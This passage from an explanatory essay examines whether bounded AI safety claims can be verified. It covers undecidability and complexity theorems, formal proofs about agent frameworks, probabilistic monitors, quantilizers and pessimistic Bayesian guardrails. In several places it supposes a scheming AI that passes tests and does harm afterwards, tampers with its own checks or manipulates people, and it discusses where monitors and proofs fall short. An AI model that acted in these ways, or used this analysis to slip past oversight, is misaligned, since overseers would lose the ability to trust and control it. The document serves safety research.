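| Length of test | Unsafe programs that the test wrongly passed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | none at 4 instructions, rising to 30.2% at 24 |
| 16 steps | up to 2.9% |
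| 32 steps | up to 0.2% |
| 64 steps | two programs in all |
| 128 steps or more | none |

On the rule about secrets, the test wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs no matter how long it ran. These programs published the same endless report for both secrets but at different speeds, so at any cut-off one report was further along than the other.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". That is reassuring about random code, but the error rates exclude programs whose true status none of his methods could determine, and those are presumably the hardest. An AI's code is also not random. A system that is trying to do its job may make mistakes that show up early in a test, but a scheming system has a reason to write the rare program that passes the test and does harm afterwards. How reassuring the simulations are therefore depends on whether the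 AI is an adversary, which is part of what a safety claim has to establish.

### Finite machines and systems that always stop

In principle, exhaustive checking works for one finite machine at a time. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether it could work for all finite machines at once, and answers with Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which shows that no procedure can even list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a limited collection of objects with relations between them, such as a table of memory cells and time steps.

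The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program M, there is a sentence that describes a complete record of M's run. The record is a table with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell, in which every row follows from the previous one by M's rules and M eventually stops. A finite table of this kind exists only if M halts, so the sentence "no such table exists" is true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever. A procedure that listed all the sentences true in every finite structure would therefore identify every program that runs forever.

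Gumbau Mezquita infers that safety is decidable for one fixed, finite configuration but not across all possible finite configurations. He adds that even the fixed case can be infeasible in practice. For example, a perfect player could in theory work out all of the roughly 10^44 possible chess positions, but no computer could finish the job. He argues that checking a fixed configuration is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

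From this he derives a trilemma. No checker for highly expressive systems can have all three of these properties:

- *Soundness*: it never certifies an unsafe system.
- *Completeness*: it never rejects a safe one.
- *Tractability*: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube.

A sound and complete checker would answer every case correctly. If it were also tractable, it would solve PSPACE-hard problems quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The argument depends on this assumption (P ≠ PSPACE) and concerns the worst case. Gumbau Mezquita also writes that some cases would need exponential time, but this does not follow from P ≠ PSPACE alone.

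Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also start from Rice's theorem but reach a much more hopeful conclusion. They argue that because no general procedure can check every AI, developers should build AIs whose structure makes them checkable, starting with a requirement that the system always stops. An ordinary neural network meets this requirement because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then gives its output. If its input is L bits long, alignment is decidable because a checker can try all 2^L inputs, though for an input of 1,000 bits, roughly 125 characters of text, that means trying about 10^301 cases.

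A less demanding option is to filter the outputs. Melo and colleagues add a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output, and replace rejected outputs with a harmless one approved in advance. The combined system can't produce an output that the judge would reject. Its safety therefore depends on the judge, and they admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty. If the output is itself a program, the judge faces the same problem as Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper.

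Agents raise another problem, because a language model that stops after each answer is no longer guaranteed to stop when it runs in a loop where each answer leads to another action. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with an overall step counter, or with a built-in final state that the system must reach and cannot leave. This makes the question of whether the system is aligned answerable in principle, but they stress that a system that always stops may still be badly misaligned.

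Gumbau Mezquita objects that this only moves the difficulty, because the guarantee would still have to hold across every finite configuration. He requires this because he expects an AGI to modify itself, a case he addresses in a further theorem. For a fixed system over a fixed period, the objection is weak. RobotCorp's claim covers one agent for one quarter, so the company doesn't need to certify every computer that anyone could build. The amount of work checking takes is still a serious problem for any sizeable system.

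### How hard one system can be to check

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) relates the difficulty of verifying perfect safety to a standard hard problem, which is to decide whether a logical formula with m true-or-false variables is true for all 2^m combinations of values. One combination that makes the formula false is enough to show that the answer is no, but nobody knows a fast general way to confirm a yes. The problem is coNP-complete. If an AI takes the m values as input, and acts safely when they make the formula true and unsafely when they don't, then it is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is always true. A fast way to verify perfect safety would therefore also be a fast way to solve the logical problem.

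The result assumes that "safe" means safe on every possible input. The proof also covers small error tolerances, but only those below 2^−m, the error rate of a system that fails on just one of its 2^m inputs. For all but the smallest systems, those with fewer than 30 input bits, 2^−m is less than one in a billion. The proof therefore doesn't support Yao's claim that a tolerance of one in a billion, which society might demand of a powerful AI, lies "squarely within this intractable region".

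For larger tolerances, the obvious method is to sample inputs at random. If a system fails on at least one input in a billion, a few billion random trials will probably catch it. Yao's best reply is that a highly capable AI would not encounter inputs at random. An AI that optimizes hard for the wrong goal will seek out the rare cases where its safeguards fail, so the proportion of bad inputs is a poor guide to the chance of disaster. This is a good reason to be cautious about average error rates, but it is an argument about how AIs behave, and the complexity theorem does not support it.

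Even a tiny error rate can be too high for a system that makes many decisions. Yao calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, would cause one about every 11.6 days.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, reaches the same trilemma as Gumbau Mezquita by a different route and specifies which machines each result covers. Rice's theorem applies only to systems that can carry out any computation, with no limit on memory. Today's deployed language models have a fixed context window, which limits how much text they can take in at once, and they store numbers with limited precision, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. For ordinary neural networks, the relevant result is that verification is NP-hard, so no method is fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Großmann cites a stronger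 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues for one type of transformer, showing that verifying even simple properties of it can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

Agarwal also uses a toy example to argue for a separate, statistical barrier. A system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold, θ. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that tries no input in that gap can't tell them apart, and n trials always leave some untested gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide.

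The argument is correct for a checker that can only try inputs and watch outputs. But anyone who can open the file and read "θ = 0.04" has the answer immediately. The barrier applies only to checkers that never look inside the system, though Agarwal treats it as a limit on every fast checker. Reading the weights of a large language model is vastly harder than reading one number, but that difficulty is practical, and the statistical theorem doesn't address it.

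To show the trade-off on a real network, Agarwal trained one with two inputs and 32 internal units to keep its output at or above 0.5 throughout a square region. The checking method works through the network layer by layer to compute guaranteed bounds on its output. It is sound and fast, but the bounds get looser as the region grows. It certified the property on regions covering up to 49% of the square and reached no verdict on those covering 64% or more. This is weaker evidence of incompleteness than it seems, because the network gave the right answer at only 95% of the test points, so the property may not have held on the whole square.

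Agarwal advises anyone making a safety claim to state which of the three properties their method gives up. Exact solvers give up speed. Layer-by-layer limits, like those in the experiment, give up completeness and cover only a chosen range of inputs. Benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) give up soundness, since a dangerous system can pass them. Agarwal puts all current evaluations of alignment in this group.

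### What is left for a bounded claim

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed dozens of impossibility theorems and conjectures, including several about social choice and machine learning that are unrelated to halting. They trace both the uncontainability of superintelligence and the general unverifiability of software to Rice's theorem. They conclude that 100% guarantees of safety are impossible but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". This is a notable concession from Yampolskiy, who rejects partial safety.

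Adding a probability to a claim does not make it decidable. HaltHarm's chance of injuring people is either 0 or 1, so a checker that could decide, for every program, whether the chance of harm is at most 1 in 10,000 would still solve the halting problem. Randomizing the checker does not help either. Pérez-Acle shows that a randomized checker that was right at least two-thirds of the time on every program could be converted into one that was always right, which is impossible. Brcic and Yampolskiy are right only in the more limited sense that evaluators can bound the failure rate of one particular system, with some chance of error, if they can test it under conditions that resemble real use.

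A proof about one particular system is also possible, but nothing guarantees that one exists. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of mathematical rules that can express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Gumbau Mezquita notes that these could include the statement that a particular system is safe. The Goldbach program's safety might be unprovable in this way, but a program designed to be provable would be a much better candidate for a proof.

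The undecidability theorems therefore do not apply to claims like RobotCorp's. They concern all programs, all finite machines or an unlimited future, whereas RobotCorp's claim is about one agent over three months. The complexity results are relevant, however, because they show that checking such a claim may require a great deal of computation in the worst case.

A developer needs only one safe system and can discard every design the checker rejects, so the checker need not be universal. A sound checker that rejected 99.9% of safe designs would still be valuable if one of the designs it accepted was highly capable. No theorem in this section rules out such a checker, but the systems that sound checkers accept today are mostly small programs and small networks.

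## Proving a claim about one particular system

Engineers can often write a particular program so that it has a short proof, even though nobody can build a checker that works for every program. Formal verification means proving, in steps that a computer can check, that a system meets a specification. Engineers start with an exact description of the system, usually its code, and an exact specification. If the specification covers anything outside the computer, such as a robot's arm or a patient's heartbeat, they also need a world model that includes it.

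A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which must be an axiom, an assumption about the system or the world, or a consequence of earlier statements under a fixed rule of logic. A proof checker is a program that checks each statement and rejects the proof if any fails. Finding a proof can be very hard, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is easy. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a checker of only 300 lines of Python that can handle proofs from all of mainstream mathematics.

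If the description of the system and the assumptions are accurate, the proof guarantees that the system meets the specification in every case, including cases nobody thought to test.

### Messages to an approved list

Suppose RobotCorp's agent can contact people only through a short mail program:

```
sent = empty list
repeat forever:
    get the next address and text from the agent
    if the address is in APPROVED:
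        add the address to sent
        transmit the text to the address
```

APPROVED is a list that the company wrote, and no line of the program changes it. The specification is that every address in the record `sent` is also in APPROVED. The proof works by induction, which means showing that the rule holds at the start and that no step can break it:

1. At the start the record is empty, so it contains no unapproved address.
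2. Suppose the rule holds just before a request arrives. If the new address is not in APPROVED, the program skips it and the record stays the same. If the address is in APPROVED, the program adds it, and the record still contains only approved addresses.
3. The rule therefore holds after any number of requests.

The program transmits a text only after adding its address to the record, so it never sends anything to an address outside the list. The proof covers every address and every text that the agent could submit, far more than anyone could test. Its conclusion holds for as long as its assumptions stay true.

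A program that meets this specification can still harm someone. Suppose the agent writes to a mechanic on the list that a robot's power is off when it is on. The mechanic reaches into the machine and loses a hand. The program has still met its specification, which restricts who receives messages but not their content.

If A stands for the assumptions and R for the rule, the proof establishes

A ⇒ R

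To conclude that nobody gets hurt, RobotCorp would also need A to be true and R to rule out harm. A proof checker can't confirm A, since whether the factory's computer runs this program is a fact about the factory. The mechanic's injury shows that R doesn't rule out harm.

RobotCorp could try to prove that no message ever leads to an injury. That would take a world model good enough to predict what a mechanic would do after reading any possible message. RobotCorp could instead narrow the program so that the agent can send only part numbers. This program would be much easier to reason about, but the agent would be less useful.

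### Proof as a condition for running

Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, want powerful AI to run only if it comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Computer chips would not run software without such a proof, and DNA synthesizers, drones and chip factories would have similar restrictions. People would control the specifications, with help from AI. An AI could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. Nobody would have to trust that AI, because even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible.

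Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to discover how to do a task, and AI to then rewrite the discovery as ordinary code. Only that code would run, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Much of a modern AI's ability may not survive the rewriting. The *Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a physicist who can program a method for steering a rocket, but not the method they use to recognize their own mother. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that an AI may have to reach human level before it can turn all its knowledge into code, and that some researchers think this would be too late.

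Tegmark and Omohundro call this "the only path to controllable AGI" in their subtitle, and part of their argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any statement true in every situation that fits a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so they reason that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may well find that way.

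This is right for a finite machine with a complete description, since a proof could list every state. But even for a small computer, that list can be far too long to write down. Engineers who can't find a proof therefore don't know whether the system has a flaw or merely lacks a proof of manageable length. The theorem gives them no reason to think that a safe system will have a proof they can use.

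Tegmark and Omohundro argue more convincingly that an adversary can manufacture evidence but not a valid proof of something false. A scheming AI could behave well throughout a test, but it couldn't get a false theorem past a sound checker. This protects the reasoning from A to R but not A itself, because people still have to rely on ordinary evidence to decide whether the assumptions are true.

### World model, specification and verifier

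Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, developed these ideas into a more general scheme. The 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro. A "guaranteed safe" AI in their sense has three parts:

- a *world model*, which predicts what would happen as a result of each thing the AI might do;
- a *safety specification*, which defines mathematically which of those effects are acceptable;
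- a *verifier*, which produces a guarantee, with numbers, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee can be a proof that harm never happens, a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation. A bounded safety claim needs the second of these. If the verifier can approve each of the AI's outputs before anyone acts on it, nobody has to understand how the AI produced it.

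Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5. At level 1, the model is a black box that learned to simulate the world. Human experts have fully checked a level 3 model, and a level 4 model comes with a proof that it is a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 also has no world model, but because the specification holds in every possible world. They rank specifications on a similar scale, from no specification, through hand-written rules for limited properties at level 3, to a complete account of everything people might want at level 7.

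The proof about the mail program would reach level 5 on the first scale, since it holds no matter what happens outside the computer, but only level 3 on the second. This is typical, because proofs are most secure when the specification concerns only the computer, and such specifications leave out most of what people mean by harm.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behavior both accurate and understandable. They suggest specifying a range of actions a person might take and requiring the AI to be safe for all of them. For example, a self-driving car's world model might allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to running speed. Engineers wouldn't have to predict which way the pedestrian would go, but the car would have to leave room for all of those movements.

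### A guarantee that doesn't rely on the AI

A recent proof about AI agents avoids modeling either people or the AI. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified PocketFlow, a deliberately small agent framework. An agent framework is the software that receives an AI's chosen actions and carries them out on files and other tools.

The proof treats the AI as a procedure that might return any action the framework accepts. It assumes nothing about why the AI chooses one action over another, so it applies equally to an obedient model, a broken one and a scheming superintelligence.

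The proof has the same structure as the one for the mail program. Moon and Varshney describe two machines, a simple one that represents the safety policy and a more detailed one that represents the framework. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to show that the simple machine never breaks the policy, whatever actions it receives, and that every step of the detailed machine matches a step of the simple one. By induction, the detailed machine never breaks the policy either. Dafny then translates the verified program into Python, the language it runs in.

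They prove that, for every possible sequence of actions, the framework:

- reads files only inside a chosen workspace;
- uses only tools on an approved list;
- stops once it reaches a fixed number of steps.

They have to assume that:

- the policy captures what its writers intended;
- every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified framework;
- the formal descriptions match the software that actually runs;
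- Dafny, its compiler and a small piece of connecting code work correctly;
- the computer and operating system underneath behave as expected.

Moon and Varshney argue that a guarantee of this kind doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable. Methods that work on the AI itself, such as training it to behave well, depend on facts about its learned behavior that get harder to check. Their guarantee depends on assumptions about ordinary software, which people can inspect and improve. This is an advantage, but a more capable AI would be more likely to find any mistake in those assumptions, so people would need better evidence for them.

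The guarantee covers only what the framework can detect. It doesn't cover lying or manipulation, because detecting them requires understanding what the AI's words mean. It also wouldn't settle RobotCorp's claim. If the agent has permission to merge code, a framework like this can restrict where the code goes, but it can't determine whether a robot running that code will crush someone's foot.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

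Until recently, formal verification was limited to a few small, critical programs because proofs took so much work to write. Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort for one of them, the operating system kernel seL4, "gargantuan". AI models can now do much of this work. Moon and Varshney had two of Anthropic's Claude models write the formal descriptions, specifications and proofs. In four runs on two small agents, the Dafny verifier accepted every final proof, and checking each path through an agent took at most 2.5 seconds.

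One of the specifications was partly empty. Moon and Varshney had given the AI a template for the safety rules, and one of the two agents didn't fit it. When the AI could see that agent's code, it left part of the template blank. The corresponding rule then applied to a record that never had anything in it, so it was automatically true, just as someone who owns no cars can truthfully say that all their cars are insured. The specification passed three quality checks designed to catch bad specifications, and Dafny accepted the proof.

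When the AI had to write the safety properties without seeing the code, it adapted the template's terms to the agent and produced a substantive rule. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each rule applies to something. Their result shows why a valid proof isn't enough, since Dafny checked the proof correctly but the mistake was in the property being proved.

Faster progress in AI has also changed the largest plans for guaranteed safety. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports one project with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple was the project's first director. ARIA described the original plan as building a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents and offer the kind of numerical guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

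In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency canceled a competition to build specialized AI for this work because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs instead. It later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned mainly to cybersecurity. One early candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

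By May 2026 the gatekeeper was no longer the project's main goal. Ammann, the project's new director, writes in her updated plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that she considers a timely international agreement to require gatekeepers less likely than before. The project now aims to let large groups of AI agents produce verified software and hardware, and later to extend the same tools to physical systems such as energy grids. It is due to end in late 2027.

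There is good evidence that verified software can withstand attack. Ammann cites an earlier US military research program in which components such as seL4 held up under sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. AI should make such software much cheaper to produce, but this brings the original goal of guaranteeing what AI does in the physical world only partly within reach. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people will have to check those carefully.

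### Upper limits on the chance of a violation

Many rules for agents depend on facts that no program can determine with certainty, such as whether a document contains private information. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor for these cases. Before the agent takes an action, the monitor calculates an upper limit on the chance that the action would break a rule, and blocks the action if the limit is too high.

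In their example, an agent has to send a contractor a file that combines two documents. Document A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive information, and document B has a 20% chance. The agent first runs A through a tool that removes sensitive information but fails 10% of the time.

If all three facts are independent, the chance that sensitive information from A gets through is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Combining this with B gives

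0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 27.2%

But the facts may be related. The tool might fail precisely when A contains something sensitive, which would raise the risk from A to 10%. The risks from A and B might also never occur together, so that the total is their full sum:

0.1 + 0.2 = 30%

The risk cannot exceed 30%, however the three facts are related. If the company's policy were to block anything with a risk of 30% or more, a monitor that assumed the facts were independent would let the file through.

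Finding the exact worst case takes too long when an agent has handled many files. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate a slightly looser limit and prove that it is never below the true worst case. They tested the method on recorded tasks with randomly generated error rates. In one set of tasks, it blocked every action whose worst-case risk was above 20%, and took about a fifth of a second on average. A simulation that assumed independence blocked only 60% of these actions. Most of that difference seems to have come from the error rates used in the simulation, because it blocked 96% when given the highest rate in each range.

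The limit is valid only if the error rates are accurate. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest measuring these rates by testing each tool, and they assume that an attacker can't make a tool fail more often. Their method also requires knowing in advance what each command does, which is impossible when an agent writes new programs as it goes.

Risk also accumulates over long tasks. Suppose an agent combines 100 files, each with a 1% chance of containing something sensitive. The chance that at least one does is about 63% if the files are independent, but could be as high as 100% if they are not. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their limit can rise to 100% over long runs even when every individual risk is tiny. Their experiments used thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80% for a single decision, far above RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000 for a whole quarter.

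### The gap between the model and the world

The main objection to using proofs for AI safety is that a proof applies to a mathematical description, while harm happens in the real world. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a biological design AI that produces only molecules that are provably safe for humans. Proving this would require a model of what any new molecule does inside a human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He points out that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

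Knowing the laws of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation because they can't derive them from physics. Even a perfect model of the body would need accurate measurements of the particular bodies at risk.

Critics sometimes accuse supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replies that this misrepresents Dalrymple and colleagues, whose specifications can themselves refer to probabilities. A world model can also include its own uncertainty. In a simple case that they describe, the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps. If a proof shows that the system meets its specification according to the model, then in the real world it does so with a probability of at least

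(1 − ε)^n

This answer is helpful, but it also shows how accurate the model must be. Suppose RobotCorp's agent takes 1,000 actions a day for 90 days. If the model has a one in a million chance of being wrong at each action, the formula gives a chance of failure of up to 8.6% over the quarter. Reducing that to 1 in 10,000 would require a chance of error of about 1 in 900 million at each action. It is hard to imagine what evidence could support such a figure for a model that includes factory workers.

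Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. That doesn't quite follow, because an AI needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas the verifier's model has to cover everything the AI might try. The AI's understanding of the world might also be in a form that people couldn't read or check.

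Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers have also used imperfect models to make things much safer. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. But a highly capable AI system, unlike a bridge, might look for the places where its engineers' model is wrong. Some evidence also needs less modeling than a proof does. If a robot injures someone during a trial, the testers learn that it is dangerous even if nobody had thought of that kind of accident.

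The gap is probably widest for human psychology. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the scheme's supporters, recommends the approach for AIs that might be too good at manipulating people for anyone to deal with directly. A commenter asked how anyone could model human psychology cautiously enough to prove that an AI wouldn't exploit it. The method that works for pedestrians doesn't help much here, because if the model allows for everything a person might do after reading a message, including harmful actions, the verifier will have to reject almost every message. The alternative is to restrict the AI to outputs that a verifier can check, such as proofs or code with an exact specification. The commenter asked what share of economically valuable work that would leave.

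Hatfield-Dodds approves of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. The *Singapore Consensus* took a similar view in 2025. It says that formal verification can give a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, but that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. Tegmark helped coordinate the writing and Dalrymple contributed, so this wasn't only the opinion of skeptics. The report sees more promise in proofs about the code that AI writes and the software that contains it, and Moon and Varshney, and now ARIA, have concentrated on these.

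RobotCorp could use proofs in the same way. One of the conditions in its claim is that the agent can't write to the environment that checks its code. That is a precise rule about software, and engineers might well be able to prove that the software enforces it. They could then assign a much lower probability to the agent tampering with the checks. They would still have to estimate how often harmful code gets past checks that are working properly, which would take evidence about the agent, the robots and the people who work beside them.

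## Limiting how a system chooses its actions

To prove that RobotCorp's agent won't injure anyone, engineers would need a far more accurate model of the factory and its workers than any they have. Some researchers instead look for a bound in the rule an AI uses to choose its actions. The rule might keep the AI close to behavior that people already know is fairly safe, or make it assume the worst wherever plausible theories about the world disagree. This could put an upper limit on the chance of harm even if nobody can predict what each action would do.

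### Picking at random from the best actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed such a rule in a paper for a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, an AI that always takes the highest-scoring action can go badly wrong if the score omits something people care about. For example, an AI told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a trusted source of actions, such as trading plans written by experienced people. It ranks these plans by expected profit and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

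Suppose the source contains a million equally likely plans, one of which would crash the market. Picking a plan at random would have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a crash. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks at random from the 10,000 most profitable plans. Its chance of causing a crash is therefore at most 1 in 10,000, and zero if the dangerous plan is not among them.

The general proof is just as short. Let D(a) be the probability that the source produces action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer drops everything outside the best fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

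Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If h(a) is the chance that action a causes harm, then multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a)

The quantilizer's chance of causing harm is at most 1/q times the source's. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous or why, so the method does not need a full world model. An AI that maximized profit would have no such limit, because it would always choose the top-ranked plan, even if that plan crashed the market.

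*When to use quantilization* summarizes two more of Taylor's results. First, a rule that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the source cannot match this guarantee, because all the hidden harm might lie in that action. Second, among rules that respect this limit, quantilizing achieves the highest expected score. A penalty for unusual actions is a poor substitute, because an AI that maximizes its score minus such a penalty still tends to settle on one action, which could be the harmful one.

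### What higher performance costs

A smaller q gives better results but a looser bound. The table shows the chosen plan's average score, in standard deviations above the source's average. The figures are for a source whose plan scores follow a bell curve and which causes harm once in a million tries.

| q | Average score | Upper limit on the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (copying the source) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
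| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001% | 4.95 | none |

Going from 1% to 0.01% raises the average score by about half but makes the limit a hundred times looser. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure".

The same inequality also limits good outcomes. If the source finds a cure for some disease once in a billion tries, a quantilizer with q = 1% will find it at most once in ten million. To find it reliably, q would have to be about one in a billion. More generally, suppose the source achieves a feat with probability g and causes harm with probability h. A quantilizer that achieves the feat reliably needs a q of about g or less, so the best limit it can offer on the chance of harm is about

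h/g

The bound therefore holds at high capability only if the source is much more likely to achieve the feat by luck than to cause the disaster. That may be true of tasks where a system only has to do somewhat better than a good human expert, but it is hard to believe of Yudkowsky's decisive feat of engineering, which no human source would ever produce by chance. *When to use quantilization* similarly argues that the method helps only if a small improvement over human demonstrators is enough, and that it is unclear whether any important task qualifies.

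An easy way to approximate a quantilizer is to ask a language model for N answers and keep the one that scores best. The chosen answer can be harmful only if at least one of the N is, so its chance of harm is at most N times the chance that any single answer is harmful. But N would have to be enormous to find a one-in-a-billion answer. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, someone who works on a related proposal for risk-averse AI called training quantilizers an open problem.

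### The trusted source

The guarantee depends on how rarely the source causes harm. If its true rate of harm is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million, the limit at q = 1% rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. If the source causes harm 1% of the time, the limit rises to 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted sources would come from. People's past behavior is one candidate, since traders have written many plans and rarely crashed a market. But there is no such record for work that nobody has done. A language model could supply more ambitious plans, but if it were scheming, a large share of them might be dangerous, and the random choice would give little protection. Developers would first have to establish a bounded safety claim about the source, 1/q times as strict as the one they wanted for the quantilizer.

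Risk also accumulates over many choices. If RobotCorp's agent makes 1,000 choices a day for 90 days, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, it is almost certain to cause harm at least once. Keeping the total risk under 1 in 10,000 with q = 1% would require the source's chance of causing harm to be below about 1 in 90 billion per action.

Even this calculation assumes that the source is equally safe in every situation the agent encounters. The limit loosens much faster if evaluators know only how often the source causes harm over a whole run. Suppose an accident takes three separate mistakes, and the source makes each of them independently 1 time in 1,000, so that it has the accident once in a billion runs. A quantilizer with q = 1% that chooses every step separately might make each mistake 10% of the time, and so have the accident once in 1,000 runs, a million times as often as the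 source. Choosing a single plan for the whole quarter would restore the original bound of 1/q, but the source would have to supply complete plans, including how to react to whatever might happen.

The agent might choose to build another AI. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successor a quantilizer too.

### Believing the most pessimistic plausible theory

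A guardrail can also limit an agent's choices by blocking any action whose chance of harm might be too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues worked out how to bound that chance when nobody knows which theory of the world is right. A theory here is a complete set of probabilities for what the system will observe and for whether harm will follow. Each theory has a weight that measures its plausibility and rises when the theory predicts the data well.

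The theories are like a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averaged its estimates of a danger, the other members could pull the average below the correct estimate. Using the highest estimate avoids this, because it can't be lower than the correct one.

Suppose RobotCorp's agent proposes a change to a robot's code, and there are three theories about the result:

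| Theory | Weight | Chance of injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.1% | 20% |

The weighted average is about 0.04%, which looks fairly safe but is about 500 times too low if theory C is true. A guardrail that used the most pessimistic theory would block the change. If it considered every conceivable theory, it would also block nearly everything else, so it needs a rule that excludes the least plausible theories without excluding the true one.

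The argument for such a rule has four steps:

1. Before any data arrive, the true theory has some weight w, which must be above zero.
2. Misleading data can lower that weight, but the chance that it ever falls below δ × w is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a stock whose price does not rise on average. The chance that the price ever reaches 100 times its starting value can't be more than 1%, or buying the stock and waiting would make money.
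3. The guardrail keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all the more plausible ones. If α is below δ × w, the true theory stays in the set, with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. The highest chance of harm according to any theory in the set is then at least as high as the true chance.

The result holds at every moment and doesn't require the data to come from an unchanging process. If the data are independent and come from a fixed process, a simpler bound also eventually holds for certain, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data that takes.

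The bound can fail with probability δ, so δ would have to be well below 1 in 10,000 to fit RobotCorp's claim. If the true theory started with a weight of 1 in 1,000, α would have to be below 1 in 10 million. The guardrail would therefore have to take into account extremely implausible theories, and any one of them could block an action.

### How cautious the guardrail becomes

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever had a known set of features, and a hidden list determined which features paid out. The machine exploded if a single payout was too high, so the most profitable levers were also the most dangerous. Each game lasted up to 25 pulls, and they simulated 10,000 games for each guardrail and setting.

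When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked a pull and the machine often exploded. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost every pull, so there were few explosions but little reward. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories. Because there were 1,024 equally likely hidden lists, the theorem's guarantee applies only if α is below 1/1,024, which is toward the cautious end of the range.

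Another guardrail, which was given the hidden list, allowed many explosions when its threshold was a 10% chance of harm per pull, because 25 pulls at 10% each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

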